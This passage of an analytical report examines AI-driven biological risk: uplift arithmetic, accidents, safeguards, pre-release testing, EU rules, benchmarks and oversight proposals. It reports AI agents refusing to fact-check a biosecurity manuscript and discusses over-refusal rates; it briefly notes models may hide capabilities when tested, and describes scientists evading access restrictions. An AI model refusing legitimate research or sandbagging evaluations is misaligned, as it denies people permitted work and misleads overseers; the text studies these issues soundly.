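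The measurements of uplift from language models, meaning how much they help a person, need updating. There are hardly any such measurements for biological models, where the evidence is mostly demonstrations of what the software can do. The two may also matter in combination, because a language model that can operate other software could run a specialised tool for someone who couldn't use it alone.

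### How much partial help matters

Suppose AI makes one part of a harmful project easier and leaves the rest as hard as before. Sceptics say the remaining obstacles still protect everyone, while others reply that any help makes success more likely. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how both can be right.

If a project must succeed at three steps, A, B and C, in that order, its chance of success is *P = a × b × c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the chances of succeeding at each step once any earlier steps have succeeded. In the table below, AI helps only with step A.

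| Person | Step A | Step B | Step C | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.08% (step A rises to 80%) |
| Trained person | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 20% (step A rises to 80%) |
| Specialist | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 25% (step A rises to 100%) |

The novice and the trained person both become four times as likely to succeed. The novice's chance rises by only 0.06 percentage points, while the trained person's rises by 15, because almost all novices still fail at step C. The specialist, who was already good at step A, becomes only a quarter more likely to succeed. A finding of "fourfold uplift" on one step is therefore of little use for judging the danger until somebody estimates the chance of success at the other steps.

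The risk also depends on how many people try. With these figures, a thousand novices would produce the same expected number of successes as four trained people, 0.2 without AI and 0.8 with it. Nobody knows how many novices or trained people would try, which is one reason specialists can agree on the trial results and still disagree about the risk.

The calculation understates the risk because of two simplifications. AI may help with several steps at once, and doubling the chance of success at each of three steps multiplies the overall chance by eight. People can also try again after a failure. If a step has a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts give about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, provided that materials, money and secrecy last.

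Forecasters seem to expect AI to raise the risk of an outbreak by less than it raises laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift in the laboratory. The two numbers would be consistent if, for example, a quarter of the present risk came from people whom AI would help that much. The risk from them would rise fivefold while the rest stayed the same, which would double the total (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2).

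These forecasts deserve some caution. Before the Active Site results came out, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, both far too high. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey in which 70 percent of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. That answer combines a judgement about the present with a prediction, and neither is a measurement of the risk.

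### Accidents

In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026), Sudarshan and Hersman argue that researchers and policymakers have concentrated too much on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents are already common, though their consequences are usually limited. If AI lets more people do more ambitious experiments faster, the number of accidents could rise even if each experiment is as safe as before.

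If a thousand projects a year each have a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, there will be one serious accident every ten years on average. If AI triples the number of projects and changes nothing else, the average interval falls to a little over three years, even though no individual project is more dangerous and nobody intends harm.

Sudarshan and Hersman worry particularly about "gray zone actors", the under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who handle dangerous materials at the margins of normal safety practice. These actors outnumber attackers and may gain the most from a model that helps them begin work they weren't trained for. In the Active Site trial, the clearest sign of a benefit was that people with AI got further, even when they didn't finish. Unfinished work can still cause an accident, even though it would be a failure for an attacker.

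AI could also make laboratories safer, for example by catching errors in a plan or letting machines handle hazardous samples. The GovAI argument rests on reasoning about trends, and Sudarshan and Hersman say only that AI "may" raise the total risk. Still, the GovAI argument requires weaker assumptions than the argument about attacks. It holds if AI increases the amount of risky work faster than it improves safety, even if AI doesn't turn novices into experts.

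### Work that never seeks approval

The premise about product approval is the easiest to defend. Attackers never apply for approval, and accidents in legitimate early experiments happen years before any application, if there ever is one.

This premise also gives the argument the least support. Product approval doesn't catch arson either, and nobody considers that a flaw in medicines law, because other laws cover arson. The argument depends on whether comparable laws cover dangerous biological research.

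### Whether other checks catch it

Many checks could apply, including criminal law, controls on listed pathogens, conditions on public grants, biosafety committees, screening of DNA orders, and the safeguards AI companies build into their products. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article from its Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider current measures sufficient. They can point out that most of these checks apply whether or not the person used AI. An attacker would have to get past several of them, and each physical step gives someone else a chance to notice.

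The checks detect dangerous materials better than dangerous people. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Edward You, who helped write the first American screening guidance as an FBI agent, recalls that the group faced two questions, what people were ordering and with what intent. It had more expertise on the first and, You writes, did much less with the second. Chan and colleagues add that insiders can bypass checks on identity and authorisation because they already have legitimate access.

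The safeguards in AI products are the only ones on the list that operate while someone is still planning. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the safeguards. The models were from 2025, and developers have tightened access since. OpenAI now offers up to $50,000 to anyone who can find a universal way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. The offer suggests that OpenAI expects some weaknesses to remain.

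Biological AI models often have less protection. Bettelheim and Owens report a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release new models without a basic safety assessment.

The most detailed public evidence on how such safeguards perform comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report. The company described five cases in which working scientists got around its access restrictions and used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm.

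In two cases, Claude's filters blocked the most sensitive requests or left the user with weaker models that could help only a little. In the other three, the filters let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, but people connected with one case were back within days. A separate check of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse.

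Anthropic selected the cases, and nobody outside the company can examine the records. Several bans were for using Claude from a region where Anthropic does not offer it, which breaks the company's rules but not necessarily any law on biological research. The scientists' institutions and governments may have reviewed and approved the work. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence of determined efforts by state-linked researchers to use its models, "not of the imminence of biological threats."

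Even with these limits, the report supports the premise that existing checks are unreliable at the research stage. The company discovered the activity through its own monitoring, which was possible only because the scientists were using a model on servers it could observe rather than a downloaded copy.

### What oversight of early research could catch

Anthropic's report is also the best available evidence that somebody can detect worrying work early. In two of the five cases, the user was preparing a grant application, so the company saw the project before any funding agency could have. But detecting a project does not stop it, and the company could not tell from the requests what the scientists intended. It now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for users whose identity and institution it has verified.

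The United States has no record to judge by, because the government withdrew its 2024 advice on computational research before institutions could follow it. The likely effects depend on whom the oversight would reach. A university committee could question a risky design project, ask for changes or limit who receives the results, but it would have no contact with someone working alone on a downloaded model.

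Reviewing is harder because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose ten of 100,000 projects are dangerous. A review that caught eight of them and wrongly flagged one percent of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms, each of which an expert would have to investigate. Most of the projects found in Anthropic's 30-day check were ordinary science, which suggests that this problem is real. Reviewing only a narrow class of projects or models would reduce false alarms but miss any danger outside that class.

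Accidents suit oversight better, because the people involved generally want to avoid them. Sudarshan and Hersman propose four priorities:

- proof of good biosafety practice as a condition of access to high-risk AI models and other controlled tools
- a central register of incidents and near misses
- attention to safety standards by insurers, funders and investors
- containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including rules on when to halt an experiment

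Requiring a safety course for access to a restricted model gives hobbyists a reason to take one, but an attacker would look for another model. Such measures could still expose some misuse, since work done outside the required procedures is easier to notice when most laboratories follow them. Sudarshan and Hersman call biosafety the foundation of a layered defence and do not offer it as a substitute for measures against deliberate attacks.

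### Which premises are strong and which are weak

The premise about product approval is close to certain. The premise about other checks is strong for work done on a computer and for models that anyone can download. It is weaker for physical work, where suppliers or colleagues may notice a problem and biosafety rules may expose one, although none of these is dependable alone.

The evidence for uplift is strong for tasks on a computer. The laboratory evidence points to a modest benefit that may be zero, and it comes from models that were more than a year old by late 2026. Researchers have measured too little to support a confident conclusion either way about biological AI models or about trained people working at the bench. Peppin and colleagues were right to ask for evidence about the whole chain of steps, which is still missing. They also concluded that the models available at the time posed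 no immediate risk, but developers have since replaced those models.

The argument's weakest premise is that oversight of early research would catch some of the harm. This is plausible for laboratories that want to work safely and for institutions that a reviewer can contact, but nobody has shown that oversight would stop a determined individual. The argument is therefore more persuasive about accidents and institutional research than about the deliberate attacks that most assessments have focused on.

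## Finding dangerous capabilities before release

Oversight of early research can prevent harm only if someone notices the danger in time. An AI model's developer usually has the first chance to notice, and much of the testing that outsiders hear about happens shortly before release. By then the company has paid for the training, its staff may have used the model for months, and a thief could have copied it.

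### Six chances to notice

How early a discovery is depends on what people can still do about it. Someone could notice a dangerous capability at six points, and as of late 2026, different people are looking at each one.

| Point | What someone could notice | Who looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Data likely to teach a model about dangerous organisms or toxins | The developer, if it chooses to |
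| Training | Rising scores on tests of unfinished versions | The developer |
| Internal use | What the model can do for the developer's own staff | The developer; a few authorities receive summaries or reports |
| Release | Test results and the strength of the safeguards | Large developers, testers they invite and some government bodies; for most biological AI models, nobody on record |
| Physical production | A suspicious order or an unsafe experiment | DNA suppliers, biosafety committees, inspectors |
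| Harm | An unusual illness or poisoning | Doctors, health agencies, police |

Even an attack might not reveal how much an AI model had contributed. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* predicts that the first people to misuse AI in this way will be people who could almost have managed without it. Investigators would struggle to prove that the AI made the difference.

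The earliest step a developer can take, before there is any model to test, is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models gives such filtering as an example of a suitable safety measure, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. But at this stage the developer has to guess what a model would learn from the data, so it may keep something harmful or remove something that vaccine researchers need.

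While a model is being trained or used only inside the company, outsiders depend mostly on what the developer writes about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest models, has a section on their use inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before staff start using a new model. The report discusses this review in its chapter on misalignment, the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes, and not in connection with biological weapons.

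### How the largest developers test

Large developers combine several kinds of test. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated tests, uplift trials with human participants, and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

Anthropic compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had written that whether the previous version, Mythos 5, reached CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly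 help well-resourced attackers.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, finds that Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on red teaming. The model failed to give good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for the higher threshold dated from May. Human judgement may be the best way to decide whether a model could replace an expert, but it takes time, and outsiders can't repeat it to check the result.

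OpenAI also uses two levels, called High and Critical, with separate tests for each. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) highlights several new tests. In one, the model had to carry out a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms, without human guidance after the start. The project would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning score on this test. The result may still be informative, but the company has not said in advance which score would make it change its plans.

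OpenAI also lets outsiders test some models before release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public launch.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability since earlier models, with no sudden jump. More importantly, when SecureBio tested an early version with one layer of protection switched off, the model itself rarely refused a set of hazardous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

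Versions with every protection in place had refused throughout, so the flaw might not have endangered anyone, but OpenAI repaired a second line of defence before launch because an outsider had found the weakness. This is good evidence that testing before release can change what a company releases, but weaker evidence that it catches problems early, since SecureBio first saw the model about three weeks before the public did.

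Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often have little time, little information and limited access to the model. Finding no dangerous capabilities under these conditions is weaker evidence that the model has none than the same result from a thorough search.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

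The voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of the most closely regulated general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that a developer may show compliance in another way, but a company that signs takes on fairly specific commitments.

The company has to examine four kinds of risk in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it must develop scenarios of how each risk it identifies could cause harm in the real world. It then analyses each risk by testing the model and by using information that doesn't depend on the model.

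Before placing the model on the market, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks it found and what it did about them. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, another law firm's summary, describes lighter evaluations at set points throughout the model's life. Once the model is on the market, the company must also reassess its overall safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

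On paper, the Code covers more of a model's life than a single test before launch would, but several of its terms are vague. Charnock and colleagues point out, for example, that it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. One company could offer an evaluator a month with an unprotected model, another could offer a few days with the public version, and both could call the access appropriate.

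### Test results that regulators can't compare

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that current rules give developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk and report it to the AI Office. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the results are hard to compare.

Suppose one company reports that its model doubled novices' accuracy compared with using the internet alone, and another reports that its model scored three times as high as specialists on a written examination. An official can't tell which model is more dangerous, because the first figure measures uplift, the change in what people can do with the model, while the second measures the model's own test performance. GovAI recommends that companies report uplift in a standard format, which would at least let officials compare similar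 measurements.

GovAI also finds that evaluations have focused mostly on standard external release, the version that any customer can use. Developers give less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, which are growing and offer vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. For example, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

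A test of Fable's safeguards doesn't show how much help a Mythos user can get. Those users are likely to be trained scientists with laboratories, the group for whom a little extra help could matter most. Anthropic did run its biological tests on Mythos 5.1 itself, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reports biological and chemical tests of a life sciences model that the company offers only to approved users. But the danger also depends on how well a company vets applicants and whether it would notice if an approved user changed projects.

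GovAI's third concern is that regulators can see little of how companies monitor worrying results, who hears about them and what the company then does. GovAI's earlier report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. A regulator could therefore receive a full set of test scores and still not know how well the company protects the public.

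### What governments do

Britain's AI Security Institute regularly evaluates the most advanced models. It is the best-funded government body of its kind in the world and will receive another £120 million, according to 凤凰网's *英国投1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI等提供模型额度支持* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report.

Other governments buy some of their expertise from outside organisations. In February 2026 the AI Office chose a consortium led by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio is developing the consortium's biological tests and previously won a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026).

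SecureBio tested OpenAI's newest model and also writes tests for the European regulator. The overlap is understandable because few groups know enough about both virology and AI, and it may help regulators learn what developers already know. But if SecureBio's tests fail to detect a dangerous capability, both OpenAI and the regulator could miss it.

By contrast, the new British AI Biosecurity Lab will first work on detecting emerging biological threats sooner and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government announced the lab on October 24, 2026, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the companies' contribution will consist of credits for using their models, along with trusted access and technical support.

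Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is not among those tasks. The lab will mainly help at the last point in the table, by detecting outbreaks sooner. That would be valuable whether or not AI was involved, but it would not reveal what an unreleased model can do.

The lab may still affect the early stages in two ways. First, it will work with Britain's medicines regulator to "inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines," so the agency, which would otherwise first see a drug late in its development, will have some contact with the tools used to design it. Second, the lab's scientists will be trusted-access users, and the conditions OpenAI and Anthropic set for their access could become a good or bad example for other institutions.

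### Two surveys of biological AI models

Nearly all the testing described so far applies to large general-purpose models. Universities build most published biological AI models. A protein or DNA model usually falls outside the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, so the Code doesn't apply to it.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* gives the fullest picture of what these developers do. Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA security work, commissioned the survey. Epoch searched for papers published since September 2024, found roughly 34,000, and used language models to pick out those that introduced a relevant AI model. The final database has 1,196 models, most of them biological, but it also includes the leading language models.

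Only 2.5 percent of the 1,196 models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 2.3 percent had a reported test for dangerous capabilities. Epoch found documented safeguards for 3.2 percent overall, but the share was 95 percent among the leading language models and 1.4 percent among the rest.

About 30 models, or 2.5 percent of the database, had a documented risk assessment. Leading language models made up 60 percent of those, leaving around a dozen others. Roughly 17 models, or 1.4 percent, had safeguards.

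These few include important models such as Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA, and the downloadable version of ESM3. Their developers left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data. However, Epoch did not assess whether any of the safeguards work, and it warns that some are easy to remove.

The true figures may be somewhat higher. Epoch's staff checked every entry where the software reported a safeguard, but examined only 72 models fully by hand, so they could have missed safeguards that the software overlooked. Some developers may take precautions without mentioning them in a paper. Epoch also has little information about models that drug companies keep private, such as the one that proposed H-7.

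A missing safeguard isn't always a failure. A model that predicts how well a painkiller binds to its target, for example, may not need one. Judging how worrying the figures are requires knowing how many of the models could do serious harm.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to answer that question for a smaller group of tools. Their *Global Risk Index* is the survey of 57 advanced tools that Chan and colleagues cite. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the assessors rated 13 "Red," meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber," meaning they need a closer look. The other 29 caused less concern.

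Together, the surveys suggest that many advanced biological tools deserve some scrutiny and that their developers seldom report any. The surveys can't show how many of the dangerous tools lack safeguards, because their samples differ and Epoch doesn't publish its data on individual models' safeguards. Researchers with a legitimate interest can request that data. RAND now plans an observatory that would continually find and rate new tools, with a public summary and fuller assessments for governments. It would usually find tools after their publication, because it would search the web for them.

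Testing each model separately may also miss what models can do together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that an AI agent may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole project. If a company tested its agent without a particular protein model, and the university that built the protein model tested nothing, neither would discover what the combination can do.

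### What a benchmark score shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers can give to different models. On one benchmark of practical virology knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent in SecureBio's tests, compared with 21.6 percent for human experts. These scores alone don't establish that anyone with the model is now more capable than a virologist.

Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, published a review of this kind of inference in August 2026. According to his *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), the review examines what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

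The score in the virology example counts only questions the model answered, so it leaves out the refusals an ordinary user would get. It also doesn't measure whether a person could follow the advice, obtain materials or recover from a mistake in the lab. In the Active Site trial, leading models gave novices no significant advantage in finishing the work.

Chan and colleagues describe this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its designers want to know. They cite another example, in which a language model's tendency to refuse requests was a poor guide to the risk posed by the protein sequences it produced.

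Scores can also misstate what a model can do. If the answers have leaked into the training data, the model may have memorised them and look more capable than it is. More often, in SecureBio's view, a score is a lower limit. Someone with time, money and better software tools may get more out of a model than a standard test does. Some models may recognise that they are being tested and hide what they can do. A developer could also deliberately lower its scores if a high one would bring costly obligations.

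Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an older analysis of eight developers, found that models were rapidly reaching the top scores on public tests. By August 2026, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that many tasks no longer provided useful information. The remaining hard tasks still separated stronger models from weaker ones, and recent progress was concentrated in them. Researchers believe these tasks matter most for real risks, so an average score could look almost flat while scores on them rose.

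A benchmark is still useful for comparing two models under the same conditions, or one model before and after a change. It can also help rule out a danger. If testers have tried hard to get the best performance from a model and it still lacks some essential knowledge, it probably can't supply that knowledge to an attacker.

A high score shows only that one possible obstacle, lack of information, may be gone, and that somebody should look at the others. This next step is unusually hard in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological capability is harder to observe and measure than the ability to attack computers. An evaluator can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, but nobody should make a pathogen to test a model's advice.

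Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes are the closest alternative. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology questions and answer harmless ones, calls such trials expensive, slow and limited by ethics. SecureBio suggests that researchers record where trial participants went wrong, then use a benchmark to check whether a newer model would have given better advice. A few trials could then make many cheaper benchmark tests more informative. Every leading developer has cited SecureBio's benchmarks, but how well benchmark scores track real risk remains an open question, as SecureBio acknowledges.

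### The cost for small laboratories

Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, by SecureBio's estimate, and a laboratory trial large enough to be reliable costs millions. A large AI company can afford both, but a university group that trains a protein model on a modest grant can't. If the group had to pay for either, it might not publish the model.

The usual reply is that each group doesn't have to develop its own test. Running an existing benchmark costs a fraction of what it costs to make one. Reusing benchmarks works better for language models than for biological ones, because a protein model that can't read English can't answer written questions. Someone would have to develop suitable tests for each type of model, and it makes more sense for a government or a charity to pay for that than for the first group that needs one.

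Testing can also be selective. The 29 tools in the RAND index that were neither Red nor Amber would be poor candidates for an expensive evaluation. For initial screening, RAND is developing an online calculator that estimates a biological tool's risk from the characteristics and release plans its creators enter. H-7's makers could probably use it without hiring a specialist. RAND says the result won't serve as a safety certificate, and it couldn't reasonably do so, because the developers supply the answers themselves.

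About a fifth of the models in Epoch's database are adaptations of an existing model, and 58 of those build on one family of protein models, ESM-2. One careful evaluation of a popular base model could therefore be useful to dozens of groups. It would not show that all the adaptations are safe, because further training can give a model new abilities.

### False alarms

A test can wrongly label a harmless model as dangerous. SecureBio argues that in biology, missing a real danger is far worse than raising a false alarm. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *M* the cost of missing the danger and *F* the cost of restricting a harmless model. Restricting the model is the better choice when

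*p × M > (1 − p) × F*, or equivalently *p > F / (F + M)*.

If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model once the probability of danger passes about 9 percent. If it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1 percent. At that threshold, a developer would restrict almost any model it was unsure about, including many that would help to cure diseases. The argument from asymmetry is sound, but it depends on an honest estimate of *F*, the harm from a false alarm, which grows with the number of researchers who lose a useful tool.

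Safeguards that act on individual requests also cause false alarms. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it admitted that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although on average they acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Two months later it cut the number of blocks on biology by about 85 percent (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), but it continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

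Turner ran into the problem while writing his review. He asked AI agents to check the manuscript's facts, but nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he finished the checking himself.

His experience fits a pattern in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The most cautious models refused some questions they should have answered, but most of those questions were close to dangerous knowledge, and few concerned ordinary biology. SecureBio takes this as a sign that developers can reduce the problem by specifying more precisely what models should refuse. That is encouraging for most biologists, but less so for those who study vaccines, outbreaks or biosecurity, because their daily work is close to dangerous knowledge. Trusted access programmes are meant to help these researchers, which is another reason to test the programmes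 properly.

### Results too sensitive to publish

The most informative tests of a dangerous capability closely resemble the danger, so their questions and a model's correct answers could help an attacker. The 2022 drug-discovery experiment had this problem because it was meant as a warning but also produced a list of possible poisons.

Researchers now withhold many details of these tests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 evaluations, makes two paired examples public and keeps the full set under restricted access. OpenAI asked two specialists in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra would produce new ideas for biological threats. They worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI published only their general verdict, that the model showed "weakness" at this, and explained that specific findings could be a safety risk.

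Keeping test questions secret makes errors harder to find, because nobody but the developer can judge whether the questions were too easy. SecureBio's answer is to share the material privately with outside auditors and publish a detailed account of the method, though it concedes that this only partly solves the problem. Auditors need access and time, and Charnock and colleagues found that companies often limit both.

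A small laboratory that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities would have to store the hazardous results on computers that its students use for everything else. It could avoid this by asking an institute with secure facilities to run the test. But it would then have to hand over the model before publishing it, and most countries do not require universities to do that.

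## Proposals for oversight at the research stage

In most countries, a university that trains a protein-design model can publish it without telling any authority what the model can do. Proposals to change this differ mainly in what would trigger a review. The trigger could be a developer releasing a model, a laboratory creating hazardous data, a scientist applying for a grant or starting a project, or a user asking for access to a powerful tool. Liability applies only after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying damages can influence people much earlier.

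An invented example makes the proposals easier to compare. A university group trains a model to design enzymes for cold-water laundry detergent. The model has 600 million parameters and is trained on 200 billion tokens of public protein data, which takes about 7×10^20 operations by the same rule of thumb as for ESM3. A public grant paid for the work, and the group wants to let anyone download the model when the paper is published.

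### When a developer releases a model

Qureshi and colleagues, who argued that the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk should cover ESM3, propose four remedies:

- The Commission could decide that a wide range of tasks within protein science is enough to make a model general-purpose. It could then designate ESM3 as having systemic risk, publish the decision and inform the developer.
- It could revise its Guidelines by dropping the language requirement, adding an exception to it, or accepting models that do many different things within one field.
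- The EU's legislators could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, by adding biological AI models to its list of dual-use exports or by requiring risk assessments in the proposed Biotech Act.

Designation would oblige the developer to assess whether its model could help someone make a weapon, and to reduce that risk. Very few developers of biological models now report any such assessment. The developer would bear the cost, which a company could probably afford more easily than a university laboratory could.

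Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest remedy in the short term and also want the Commission to revise the Guidelines. It can make that revision alone, but the compute threshold would still leave out the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. Amending Article 51 would fit the problem best, because the Commission could then consider how dangerous a model is instead of how broad, but it would take the longest. Export controls could limit the spread of models across borders, but Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that these controls would not stop misuse inside the EU.

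A developer could fairly object that nobody has measured the danger, and the Commission would need evidence of it to defend a designation in court. Relying on the assessment to supply that evidence would be circular, because the duty to measure would begin only after the Commission had found that the model had high-impact capabilities. A short preliminary test, perhaps at the request of the Commission's scientific panel, would avoid this problem.

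### When a laboratory creates hazardous data

A model's abilities depend heavily on its training data, so some researchers want to control the most hazardous data before any developer can use it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
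|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread and cause disease | Approval for each use |
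| 4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would run their code inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system that holds the data, and could take out only results that had passed a check. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way, but such systems have not yet been shown to work for training large AI models.

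Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply only to newly created data and would bind private laboratories as well as universities. The board would lift restrictions on data about a disease causing a serious outbreak, because sharing it quickly can save lives.

These controls would reveal a risk before there was any model to test. Some evidence suggests that they would work. ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left out certain viral data, did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But Chan and colleagues cite a later study of Evo 2 which found that such filtering is not enough by itself once a model is public. This strengthens the case for protecting the data, since relying on each developer to leave it out is risky.

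Because secure computing on this scale is expensive, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. User fees would cover some of the running costs.

The framework assumes that a model needs hazardous data to acquire hazardous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone, and many sequences are public. If models can learn enough from those, restricting access to new laboratory measurements will achieve little. They reply that the levels are hypotheses for researchers to test, and that producing biological data takes money and expertise, whereas code and computing power are widely available. They also see an advantage for open science, since developers can publish a model with less worry if the data needed to make it dangerous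 is secure.

### When a scientist applies for a grant

Funding agencies could act without waiting for a new law. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that NIH developed rules to protect human research subjects at its own hospital before legislators took up the issue, and that it worked with leading geneticists on the first guidelines for genetic engineering. An agency could similarly require applicants to say what a planned model might enable and to assess it again before release.

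The agency would then learn about a model while it was still being planned. The cost would come out of the grant, so slightly less money would be left for research unless budgets grew.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept funding rules only as a stopgap, because the rules miss companies that need no grant and leave the judgement to an agency that wants its projects to succeed. But they may work better for biological AI than for laboratory work. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Axios that many of drug companies' tools and datasets are proprietary, so access is already restricted. Guerra was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Public funders pay for much of that work.

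### When a project begins

Institutional review would cover projects that need no grant if the law required it of everyone. The 2024 US guidance on computational work was voluntary.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a procedure for pathogen data that would also suit design models. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist would classify the project, ideally with a simple online tool. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the national board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

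A regional committee would be useful to firms too small to run their own, such as the maker of the hay fever tablet H-7. The committee would learn about a risky design project even if nobody ordered any DNA. Institutions would have to provide staff time, and scientists would have to wait for an answer.

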